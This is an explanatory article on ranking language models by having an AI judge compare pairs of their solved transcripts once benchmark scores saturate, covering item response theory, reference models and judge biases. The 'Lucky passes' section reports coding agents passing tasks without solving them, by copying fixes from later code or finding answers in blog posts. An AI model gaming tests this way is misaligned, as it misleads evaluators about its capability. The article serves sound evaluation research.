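# Ranking AI models by pairwise comparison of their solved transcripts when benchmark scores are saturated

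## Why solved tasks can still tell models apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to measure what language models can do, and they usually report the share of tasks solved. Once several models solve nearly everything, this score no longer separates them, even though two models that both score 99% may still be far apart on harder work. Comparing pairs of transcripts from tasks the models solved can recover some of that difference.

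A transcript is the full record of a model's attempt at a task: its reasoning, its messages, its calls to tools such as a command line, and the tools' output. A solved transcript ends in a correct result. The evaluator gives another language model, the judge, two solved transcripts of the same task from different models and asks which came from the more capable model. A single verdict is weak evidence, but verdicts over many tasks and many pairs of models can be combined to estimate capability. The evaluator compares the target model, whose capability they want to know, with reference models whose capability has already been measured. The target model's wins and losses against the reference models place it on their scale.

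The most direct test of the method is *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), in which Hamada, Yeon and colleagues recreated past moments of saturation from older models and benchmarks. They gave judges only correct transcripts of tasks that the strongest models at the time had solved, then compared the resulting estimates with the target models' performance on harder tasks that the judges never saw.

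### How benchmarks saturate

Researchers have used "saturation" loosely, sometimes to mean that models have reached human level and sometimes that scores have stopped rising. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define it as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably distinguishes the top models. Those models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed on the benchmark. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, since models can pass human level and still differ measurably.

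Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for cases where models have similar scores that are still some way below the ceiling. Five models that all score about 40% may share a weakness that the next training method removes. In slides on the study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind it, gives the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end.

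To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. The study calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, 20, instead of the full 400, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. The standard error is then 7.8 percentage points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which the study labels "high" (0.7 to 0.9).

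Of the 60 text-only benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or higher. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Larger test sets saturated less. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private.

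The "nearly half" figure depends on how the index is calculated. In the example above, calculating the standard error from all 400 questions would shrink it to 1.7 points and lower the index to 0.05, which counts as "low", with the scores unchanged. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change on their own data, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely moved (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the leaders are stuck at 40% can still have a high index. The 29 benchmarks are therefore ones whose scores no longer separate the leaders, and some may be stagnated in the study's own stricter sense. For comparing solved transcripts, the relevant unit is the individual item. An item is saturated when the strongest available models solve it, and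 a benchmark that is far from saturated may contain many such items.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark validly measures a well-defined skill, convergence near the top may mean that the models have mastered it. It is harder to establish whether the benchmark does measure the skill. Schmon, in *Measuring the Ruler* (2026), argues that a score supports a claim about capability only once someone has validated the benchmark for the system in question, and that one benchmark can support different inferences about systems with different optimisation histories. On this view, saturation is itself evidence about the relation between test and model, and a reason to look at how a model reached its answers, which the score leaves out.

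### What evaluators lose

The loss matters most to people who use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that ties precautions to levels of capability. Tests help with these policies mainly by ruling out dangerous capabilities. If a model fails most of a set of tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones, its developer can argue that the model falls short of the threshold. The developer loses that argument once the model solves the whole set, because the score then puts a lower limit on the model's capability but no upper limit. According to Hamada and colleagues, saturated benchmarks can also no longer inform safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. The EvalEval Coalition notes that regulators have a similar problem, because regulation needs measuring tools that stay stable.

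Researchers keep building harder tests, but these cost more to make as models become more capable. If an evaluator wants 50 new tasks that would each take a skilled person 32 hours, and pays two people to attempt each one to measure its difficulty, the attempts alone take 3,200 hours of expert work. Inventing the tasks and checking the marking add to that total. The process also takes months, during which the models improve. Some benchmarks stay difficult by continually replacing their questions, but according to Hamada and colleagues, they cost much more to run than the alternatives.

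Another approach takes less work because it reuses existing scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines around 40 benchmarks of differing difficulty to place around 200 models on one scale of capability. This works well for tracking progress over years, since a model that has saturated one benchmark usually still has room to improve on another. But it requires at least one benchmark hard enough that the strongest model has not saturated it, because otherwise the scores put no upper limit on that model's capability.

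### What a ceiling hides

The reason lies in the shape of the curve that links capability to success. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test questions together, describes the curve with a short formula:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given model solves a given item. The model's capability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b, are on the same scale, so only the difference between them matters. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as θ passes b. The guessing floor, c, is the chance of success for a model with no relevant ability. It is 0.25 for a multiple-choice question with four options and 0 when the model has to write its own answer.

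The θ scale has no natural unit. In Hamada and colleagues' fit for science questions, OpenAI's May 2024 GPT-4o has a θ of −0.16 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 has a θ of 0.92, so one unit is roughly the difference between those two models.

Suppose two hypothetical models, one unit apart at θ = 1.5 and θ = 2.5, answer four-option items with a = 1.5 and c = 0.25. On an easy item, with b = 0, the weaker model has a(θ − b) = 2.25, so the formula gives its chance of success as 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(−2.25)), or 93%. The stronger model's chance is 98%. On a hard item, with b = 2, their chances are 49% and 76%. The table adds a very easy item. The last column shows how many items of each kind an evaluator would need for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

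| Difficulty b | Success at θ = 1.5 | Success at θ = 2.5 | Gap | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.3 points | about 2,070 |
| 0 | 93% | 98% | 5 points | about 113 |
| 2 | 49% | 76% | 27 points | about 24 |

The gap between the models is the same in every row, but the share of it that shows up in the score changes. Ho and colleagues describe the same curve for whole benchmarks. It is flat at the bottom, where bad and very bad models score alike, rises in the middle, and is flat again at the top, where a good model and an extremely good one both get 100%. Comparing models by score works only on the rising part, and models now pass through it quickly.

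Adding more equally easy items would help in principle, as the last column shows, but two thousand is a lot of items to need for detecting a gap as large as one unit. The calculation also assumes that every item is marked correctly, and a few wrong answer keys would make a 0.3-point difference meaningless.

### Reading the solutions instead of counting them

A benchmark score records only whether each attempt succeeded. Near the ceiling, almost every attempt does, and the score ignores everything else in the transcript. The method therefore uses only the correct transcripts, comparing them in pairs to judge which one came from the more capable model.

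Lucky guesses are one reason correct transcripts can differ, but a small one on saturated items. On a common reading of the formula's guessing floor, a model either works an item out or guesses, and guesses succeed with probability c. The weaker model guesses more often, so more of its correct answers are lucky. On the hard item above, about 35% of the weaker model's correct answers would be guesses, against 11% of the stronger model's, and a careful reader of the transcripts might well spot them. But on the easy item the figures are 2.6% and 0.6%, and saturated items are easy by definition. If solved transcripts from saturated items carry much information about capability, most of it has to come from differences between competent solutions, such as the route a model took or how it noticed and repaired a mistake.

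Hamada and colleagues print a pair of transcripts that shows such a difference. The task, from the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, asks for the possible energies (the eigenvalues) of a simple quantum system. Two models chose the correct option, so each gets one mark on the benchmark. One was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, with a measured capability of 0.01 on harder science items. The other was glm-5.2, at 1.71. The gpt-oss-20b transcript is 722 characters long. It states the key fact as a standard result, checks it briefly and picks the option. The glm-5.2 transcript is three times as long and derives the fact from two properties of the matrices involved.

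This pair alone is weak evidence. A very strong model might also answer an easy question in two lines because it doesn't need a derivation, and a developer may have trained its model to explain everything at length. A judge that simply preferred longer answers would get this pair right for a bad reason. The case for the method therefore depends on whether the verdicts, taken together, agree with a separate measure of capability, not on how plausible the judge's explanations sound.

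### Capability, quality and correctness

The same pair shows why the wording of the question matters. If graders are asked which answer is correct, one who looks only at the chosen option has to call it a draw, while one who reads every line would mark down glm-5.2 for saying that the squared eigenvalues sum to 1 when they sum to 2. If they are asked which answer is better, they could reasonably disagree, since some readers want the derivation and others want the result they asked for. But glm-5.2 is the more capable model, regardless of how people judge its answer.

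Paired comparison has mostly been used to judge quality, or something close to it. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the study of physical sensations, such as how heavy a weight feels, and argued that the same law covers qualitative judgements, such as how good a piece of educational work is. The method is attractive because people who could not defend a numerical score for an essay can often say which of two essays is better. If nearly everyone prefers A to B, the two are far apart on the underlying scale, and if opinion divides evenly, they are close together. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave the idea a convenient statistical form, in which each item has a strength and the strengths determine the odds that one item beats another. The early uses were mostly practical, and Bradley's later review of the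 field, *Paired Comparisons*, picks out food technology, marketing research and sport.

In Chatbot Arena, members of the public send a prompt to two anonymous models and rate which output is better (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024). Human votes are slow to collect, so researchers tried using language models as judges instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. This result did much to make automatic judging respectable. Later work refined the method. For example, one judge tested in *JudgeBench* (2024) writes its own reference answer before it compares the two responses and picks one.

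Little of this evidence carries over directly to the capability question. A reference answer helps a judge catch wrong responses, but both final answers in a pair of solved transcripts are correct. Agreement with human voters shows that a judge picks the answers people prefer, and people may prefer a clear, friendly explanation from the weaker model. A judge of capability needs to be checked against how the two models perform on tasks hard enough to separate them. Evaluators need to collect those results for the reference models before they can turn the judge's verdicts into numbers.

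## Choosing the models, tasks and transcripts

To recreate past moments of saturation, Hamada and colleagues had to decide which models to compare, which tasks to count as saturated and which transcripts to show the judge. An evaluator with a new model has to make most of the same choices.

### Models and domains

Hamada and colleagues grouped models by release date into six-month periods, except for the first period, which covers all of 2023. Each period contains eight models. In each round of prediction, the targets are the models from one period and the references are the models from the period before. For example, the references for early 2026 are the late-2025 models, which in science range from gpt-oss-20b at the bottom to kimi-k2-thinking at the top. In coding and cybersecurity, one round has only seven references because one of the early-2025 models has no results there.

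The models in each period were chosen to vary in strength, because a set of only leading models would give a good score to a method that always predicted high capability. From 2025 onwards, the main analysis includes only models whose reasoning is visible, which excludes the leading commercial models.

The tasks come from four domains:

| Domain | Benchmarks and number of items used | Total |
|---|---|---|
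| Science | ARC-Challenge (200), GPQA-Diamond (198), Humanity's Last Exam (210) | 608 |
| Maths | MMLU-Pro maths (150), the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026 (90), APEX (59), Humanity's Last Exam (263) | 562 |
| Coding | AgentBench OS (119), SWE-bench Verified Mini (50), Terminal-Bench (89) | 258 |
| Cybersecurity | InterCode-CTF (78), Cybench (39) | 117 |

In science and maths, the model reasons and writes an answer. In coding and cybersecurity it works as an agent, running commands on a computer and reading the output, so its transcripts are usually much longer. Each domain includes easier benchmarks, to supply the saturated items that the judge reads, and harder ones, to measure capability. Science and maths have results going back to 2023, enough for five rounds of prediction, while coding and cybersecurity have enough for two.

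### Splitting the items

For each round, Hamada and colleagues took the three most capable references and counted an item as saturated if all three had solved it on the first attempt. Any item that at least one of the three failed became a held-out item, which the judge never saw.

They then sorted the saturated items by difficulty into four equal groups and drew up to 25 at random from each, for a maximum of 100. This keeps very easy items from dominating the sample. The sample is the same for every model, but a model contributes a transcript only for the items it solved on its first attempt. The judge compares two models on an item only if both solved it, so a weak model takes part in fewer comparisons. If the evaluator allowed several attempts and kept a successful one, a model that solves an item one time in five could contribute as good a transcript as a model that always solves it.

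Relying on a single attempt makes the split noisy. If three models each have a 90% chance of solving an item, all three will solve it only 73% of the time, so about a quarter of such items end up in the held-out set by chance.

### Measuring capability on the held-out items

Hamada and colleagues measured capability in two steps. They first fitted the item response formula to every model's answers on all the items in a domain, which gave each item a difficulty and a discrimination. They set the guessing floor in advance. They then kept these item values fixed and re-estimated each model's θ from the held-out items alone.

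To illustrate the second step, suppose three held-out items have no guessing floor, the same discrimination of 1.5, and difficulties of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A model solves the two easier ones and fails the hardest. With equal discriminations, the most likely θ is the one at which the expected number of solved items equals the actual number. The estimate is θ = 2.12, where the chances of success are 92%, 72% and 36%, which add up to 2.0. A second model that solved two of three items, each one unit more difficult than these, would get 3.12. Fixing the item values puts both models on the same scale even though they answered different items, which matters because the held-out set changes from round to round.

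The split tends to make the held-out capability estimates too low for the three strongest reference models. An item is in the held-out set only if at least one of the three failed it. If each model has a 90% chance of solving an item, its chance of having solved it drops to 63% once we know that at least one of them failed. The fitted difficulty still implies 90%. An evaluator can avoid this bias by running the reference models again and measuring their capability only from the new attempts.

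### When every model solves every task

Only the three strongest references have to solve an item, so weaker models can still fail it. To see how much the results depend on this, Hamada and colleagues tightened the rule step by step until every reference and every target in the round had to solve each item. The table shows the squared error of pairwise judging divided by that of the baseline, which predicts that every target has the average capability of the references. A value below 1 means pairwise judging had a lower squared error than the baseline.

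| Domain | Items in the two rounds, loosest to strictest rule | Three strongest references | Six strongest references | Every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 200 to 140 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| Maths | 200 to 102 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 159 to 52 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 149 to 94 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| All four | | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Under the strictest rule, pairwise judging still has about half the baseline's error overall, but most of that advantage comes from coding and cybersecurity. In science it does slightly worse than the baseline, though the 95% interval (0.51 to 2.41) doesn't rule out a useful gain.

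Hamada and colleagues give two causes. First, as the rule tightens, the judge no longer sees the items that weaker models fail, which may be the ones where strong and weak solutions are easiest to tell apart. Second, those items move into the held-out set and change the measured capabilities. In science, the measured capability of gpt-oss-20b falls from 0.01 to −0.95 when all eight references must solve each item, while those of the strongest targets change by less than 0.05. The targets also end up closer to the references on average, which makes the baseline harder to beat.

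The harder baseline explains only a small part of the change in science. The baseline's squared error falls from 0.65 to 0.51. If the judge's error had stayed at 0.21, the ratio would have risen from 0.33 to only about 0.41, rather than to 1.18.

When every model solves a benchmark completely, the loss of informative items is a problem for its user, but the change in the held-out set is not, because it comes from how the study checks its predictions. The method might therefore work somewhat better for that user than the last column suggests, but that column is still the safest guide. It supports using the method on long agentic tasks and gives little reason to trust the method on short science questions.

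The strictest rule keeps only items that every model solves, which also makes the comparison with the baseline fairer because there are no failures to count. Under the looser rule, some targets fail items that count as saturated. A real evaluator could count those failures, but the baseline ignores them, so part of the judge's apparent advantage may come from information that an ordinary score already contains.

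### Lucky passes

Coding runs can differ a lot even when they all pass. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified by the coding agent OpenHands, run with eight models. For 47 tasks, they had enough passing runs to merge into a map of known solutions. They scored each run against a map built from other runs, based on how much of a known solution it covered and whether it moved sensibly from exploring the code to editing and testing it. They rated 20.2% of the 1,136 passing runs "ideal", 69.1% "solid" and 10.7% "lucky passes".

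In 42 of the 122 lucky passes, the agent kept trying until something worked. In 41, it made only a partial fix, which passed because the tests were incomplete. Another 19 were short runs with no testing, and five were long and unfocused. The remaining 15 took an unusual but valid route, which hardly counts as luck, and excluding them lowers the share of lucky passes to 9.4%. The cutoff is also partly a convention, because Sahoo and colleagues took the value that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot, rounded it up, and applied it to a score with different weights.

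The differences between models matter more for pairwise judging. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, but it did not follow the models' success rates. GPT-4o solved only 34.9% of its attempts, the lowest rate of the eight, yet just 4.1% of its passes were lucky and its passing runs had the third-highest average quality. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 64.6%, and 19.4% of its passes were lucky. The quality ranking stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved, which suggests that it does not simply reflect weaker models passing mainly on easy tasks, where tidy work is easier. A judge that mistook tidy work for capability would tend to prefer GPT-4o to GPT-5.2-Codex.

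Agents sometimes pass a task without solving it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists cases where agents copied a fix from a later version of the code or found the answer to a security challenge in a blog post. It also cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject half of the passing SWE-bench solutions. It makes sense to remove transcripts in which the agent looked up the answer, since they show little about whether it could have solved the task. Transcripts in which the agent solved the task itself, but clumsily, should stay, because needing many tries may well be a sign of lower capability, and removing them would make weak models look stronger.

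### Which reference models to use

A target model's estimate depends on which reference models it is compared with. When Hamada and colleagues kept only the weaker references, the error rose much more than when they kept only the stronger ones. Strong references matter most for new models, which are often near or above the top of the reference group.

The age of the references also matters. Hamada and colleagues predicted the early-2026 targets in science from progressively older references. The squared error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, a typical miss of half a unit of θ. It rose to 0.47 with references from early 2025 and to 10.39, a typical miss of 3.2 units, with references from 2023. The baseline, which averages the late-2025 references, had an error of 0.45, so it worked about as well as judging against references six months older.

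A different test seems to suggest the opposite. Hamada and colleagues measured how much more capable each target was than the best reference and found no sign that the error grew with this gap. In all four domains, the slope was close to zero and not statistically significant.

The results are consistent given the size of the gaps between targets and references. No target from late 2025 or early 2026 was more than about 0.9 units above the best reference in its round. In science, the best 2023 reference, GPT-4, is at −0.91, and the early-2026 targets are between 1.22 and 1.76, more than two units higher. The method seems to work for a target somewhat above the references, but that doesn't show whether it works for one two or three units above them.

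Models change over time in more than capability. When Hamada and colleagues kept the references fixed and chose targets from other periods, the average squared error was 0.14 for targets one period away and 0.59 for targets two periods away. Older targets were no easier to predict than newer ones at the same distance, even though older models are usually weaker. This suggests that the link between how a model writes and how capable it is changes between generations. A single period can be enough to break that link, as happened when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. The judge is normally one of the references, so old references mean an old judge, which may add to the error. But that wouldn't explain the errors on targets older than the judge.

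An evaluator should use reference models from the last six months where possible and include the strongest models whose capability is well measured. Some weaker reference models are still useful, because the evaluator needs pairs with known differences in capability to measure how often the judge picks the better model.

### Estimating difficulty from only a few models

The reference models' measured capabilities depend on the difficulty of the held-out items, and estimating difficulty well takes many models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) covers 1,000 open models on 14,042 questions, and difficulty estimates from one half of the models had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the other half. Few evaluators have nearly that many models. Hamada and colleagues list 48 in science and maths and only 23 in coding and cybersecurity. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item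 Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), estimates from tens or even hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human tests.

Small groups of models cause a problem when the results on an item are extreme. An item's estimated difficulty tends to minus infinity if every model solves it and to plus infinity if every model fails it, because the data cannot determine how easy or hard it is. An item that perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones also has no finite best estimate of discrimination. The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about plausible values that makes extreme estimates more moderate.

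Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much priors help estimates of item discrimination hold across different groups of models. They split up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks into halves and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Priors raised the share that remained from 28% to 68% on one benchmark and from 38% to 76% on another, but the estimates still depended partly on which models were in the group.

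The mix of models matters too. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable results, including model rankings, when there are few models or their capabilities aren't normally distributed. If the group contains a few models from each of several generations, their capabilities could easily cluster instead.

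With only seven or eight reference models, an evaluator probably shouldn't fit the full formula. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a case with nine reference models where the researchers used the simplest version, which estimates only each item's difficulty. Another option is to add results from older models, which help to place the items on the difficulty scale even if the models are too old to serve as references for the judge.

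In the October 2026 study, Hamada and colleagues fitted difficulty once, using every model, so the difficulty values in the early-2024 round depend partly on how models from 2025 and 2026 answered. This is harmless for checking the predictions, because the targets' true capabilities should be estimated as accurately as possible. But it also affects the references' capabilities, which an evaluator working in early 2024 would have had to measure without the later answers.

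The extra information matters most for items that every model available at the time had failed. Later successes show whether such an item has a difficulty of, say, 1.5 or 3, and failing the easier item should lower a reference's θ more. The later answers also affected how items were grouped by difficulty, though this probably matters less.

*RIDE* (2025), a project that generates harder maths problems, fitted the difficulty of 2,000 items from the answers of 35 models, then refitted it with more models. Adding two weaker models left the order of difficulty almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.997), and adding five models of mixed strength also made little difference. This result offers some reassurance, but it covers only the order of the items, while θ also depends on how far apart they are in difficulty, and five models are a small addition to 35. In the late-2025 round for coding and cybersecurity,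 someone evaluating at the time would have had seven of the 23 models in Hamada and colleagues' list. The early-2026 round is more realistic, because 15 of the 23 were already available in those domains and 40 of the 48 in science and maths. Repeating each round with only the models released by then would show how much the answers from later models helped.

### Why not run the target on the harder items?

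A weakness of the method is that the evaluator needs harder items to measure the references, and could run the target on those items too. Where possible, this direct measurement is usually the better choice. In the full fit, the 95% intervals for capability are about ±0.1 to ±0.2 in science and ±0.3 to ±0.4 in cybersecurity, while pairwise judging is typically off by about half a unit. The judge's verdicts could still serve as a cross-check.

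The judge is more useful when the target has also saturated the harder items. If the references solved between 30% and 70% of a hard benchmark, their scores measure them well. But if a new model solves 99%, its score no longer shows how far ahead it is, though its transcripts might. This situation is probably common, since Akhtar and colleagues found nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated. It is also the hardest use to check. Hamada and colleagues could test their predictions only because the held-out items still measured the targets' ability. The closest evidence is their results for targets that scored above the best reference, but only by modest amounts.

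The harder items may also be too expensive to run or unavailable. A hard agentic task can take hours of computing, the owner of a private test may refuse access, and a developer may have withdrawn the model. Transcripts of easier tasks often exist already, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also argues for keeping saturated benchmarks in use, because they can still show how efficient and reliable an agent is. An evaluator who does this will collect solved transcripts anyway. Hamada and colleagues put the cost of judging at $55 to $105 per period, and about $6 of comparisons was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity.

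Sometimes the evaluator can get the references' capabilities from another source and doesn't need the harder items. The scale that Ho and colleagues built from published scores may already include the references. If a reference lacks a score on the relevant benchmark, the evaluator may be able to predict it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, which predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. It works better when many models have scores on the target benchmark and at least one other benchmark tracks it closely. Its error varied about fortyfold across 84 models, so measured scores are much safer anchors. The outside scale also has to measure the capability the evaluator wants to compare. If the references' positions come from a broad mix of benchmarks, the result will estimate general capability, even when every transcript the judge reads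 is about cybersecurity.

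## Asking the judge: the prompt, the order and the choice of judge

After collecting solved transcripts from the target and the references, the evaluator makes each comparison with a single request to the judge. The verdict can depend on the wording of the request, which transcript comes first and which model is the judge.

### The prompt

Hamada and colleagues used one short prompt in all four domains. It gives the judge the task and two transcripts, labelled 1 and 2, and states that both reach the correct solution and that one of the two models is more capable than the other. The judge has to explain in two to four sentences which model that is, and then answer "1" or "2". They ran the judge at temperature 0, so that it picked the most likely next word at each step, and showed it every pair twice, once in each order.

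The prompt states that both solutions are correct so that the judge doesn't grade them again. Otherwise, a judge that got the problem wrong itself might choose one transcript because it mistakenly thinks the other is incorrect. For multiple-choice tasks, the prompt also lists the options in the order each model saw them. The order may differ between models, so "B" can be the right answer in one transcript and a wrong one in the other.

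The statement that one model is more capable rules out a draw. It is almost always true, but the difference in capability is sometimes small. In science, for example, the target glm-5.1 and the reference kimi-k2-thinking are 0.05 apart, which is less than the uncertainty in either estimate.

The judge writes its explanation before its verdict, so that the verdict can build on the explanation. This order matters less for a judge that reasons at length before it replies, because it has usually reached a verdict before it writes the explanation. The evaluator can still check the explanation, although the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

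The prompt doesn't define capability or list any criteria, so the judge can apply different standards to different pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this "situational preference". To test for it, they had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. The rate at which swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict fell by 16.1%.

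More consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared judges with human experts on documents averaging more than 9,000 tokens. Giving the judges criteria raised their average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it on medical reviews. Criteria for capability could also make a judge consistently reward the wrong thing. An evaluator can check this by testing the criteria on pairs of reference models for which the right answer is known.

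Small changes in wording can also affect the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reworded a judging prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten questions with two judges. The preferred response changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two batches of 20 trials on an evenly balanced question can produce different majorities even with the same prompt. Feng and colleagues found that rewording hardly affected how often a small judge contradicted itself, but this overall rate can stay the same while individual verdicts change. The evaluator should use exactly the same prompt for the reference pairs and the target, because a different prompt could change how often the judge picks the stronger model.

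### Forced choice or ties

A forced choice produces a winner even when the judge sees no real difference. Yagubyan had two judges compare 29 pairs of good responses side by side, and they often picked a clear winner. When the same judges scored each response separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan blames the forced choice, but the judges were allowed to declare a tie, so allowing ties doesn't solve the problem by itself.

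Capability estimates depend on the share of verdicts each model wins. Suppose a judge compares two models on 100 items. On 30 of them it detects a real difference and picks the stronger model 80% of the time. On the other 70 it detects no difference. If it guesses between the models with equal probability on those 70, the stronger model wins 24 + 35 = 59 comparisons on average. If it declares ties instead and the evaluator counts each as half a win, the expected total is also 59, with less random variation.

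If the judge doesn't guess evenly, forcing it to choose makes a difference in style look like a difference in capability. For example, if it favours the longer solution in 60% of the unclear cases and the weaker model writes more, the stronger model's total falls to 24 + 28 = 52. If the stronger model writes more, its total rises to 66.

Allowing ties would help if the judge could recognize when it lacked good evidence, but a judge that prefers long solutions may treat length as evidence. Judges differ in how readily they call a tie. On three of Yagubyan's questions, one judge usually called a tie while the other picked a winner. A tie option can also hide a slight but real preference that would become visible over 100 items.

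Showing each pair in both orders provides some of the benefit of allowing ties. If the judge chooses by position when it finds no difference, each model wins once, which counts the same as a tie. A forced choice in both orders is therefore a reasonable default. A tie option is most worth testing when the judge keeps citing length or presentation in its explanations.

### What the judge rewarded in one comparison

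A judge may respond to how fully a solution derives its result. Hamada and colleagues used kimi-k2-thinking to compare gpt-oss-20b and glm-5.2 on the quantum mechanics question, and it chose glm-5.2 in both orders. When glm-5.2 came second, the judge praised it for deriving the result from first principles, while gpt-oss-20b had recalled it as a "classic" property. When glm-5.2 came first, the judge added that gpt-oss-20b had left out a step.

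This criticism is correct. The question reduces to finding the two eigenvalues of a 2×2 matrix. The square of the matrix is the identity, so each eigenvalue must be +1 or −1, but this alone would allow both to be +1. The trace is also zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero, and one must be +1 and the other −1. glm-5.2 uses both facts in its derivation, while gpt-oss-20b mentions only the first.

But the judge missed the error in glm-5.2's final answer, which gives the sum of the squared eigenvalues as 1 instead of 2. Two numbers that sum to 0 and whose squares sum to 1 are +0.71 and −0.71, so the argument as written doesn't lead to glm-5.2's answer. The model's earlier reasoning has the correct version.

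Hamada and colleagues conclude that the judge rewarded answers for including a derivation, whether or not it was correct. The judge's reasoning supports their conclusion, because it treats deriving a result as a sign of greater capability than recalling one. That rule picks the right model here, but it would count against a strong model that answers easy questions briefly.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure on a much longer text. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the general subject but dealt with the orientation problem in a few sentences. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

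Hamada and colleagues also tried absolute scoring, where the judge rates one transcript at a time from 1 to 10. The judge gave both models a 6, which the prompt defines as on par with the top 1% of humans, and again missed the error. Its reasoning for glm-5.2 was that the rating should be held down because any physics expert could solve such a basic problem. The rating therefore reflected the difficulty of the question as well as the quality of the solution. Saturated items are easy for strong models, so absolute ratings on them will tend to bunch together. In a pairwise comparison, both models answer the same question, so the judge can tell them apart only by their solutions.

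### How strong position bias is

Judges can favour a transcript because of where it appears. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. To measure position bias, they showed the judges pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from 0.5. This gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

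If a judge never declares a tie, a bias of 0.192 means it picked the same position in both orders on at least 38% of pairs. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the candidate judges for coding and cybersecurity in Hamada and colleagues' early-2026 round, had a bias of 0.094. But Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so a judge that reasons first may behave differently.

Asking the same question again does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 because it favoured the same position each time. A judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others may have no average bias and still contradict itself often when the order is swapped. The evaluator should therefore also record the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the median flip rate was 9% on chatbot answers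 and 17% on harder questions where one answer was wrong, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder questions.

To measure how much verdicts vary across repetitions, Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models judge each of the 29 pairs 50 times at temperature 1, with the order chosen at random. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight pairs above 20%.

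Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 72% of the questions. This may not all be position bias, because GPT-4o-mini had written the first response in every pair. Yagubyan acknowledges that the model's preference for its own writing could explain part of the result.

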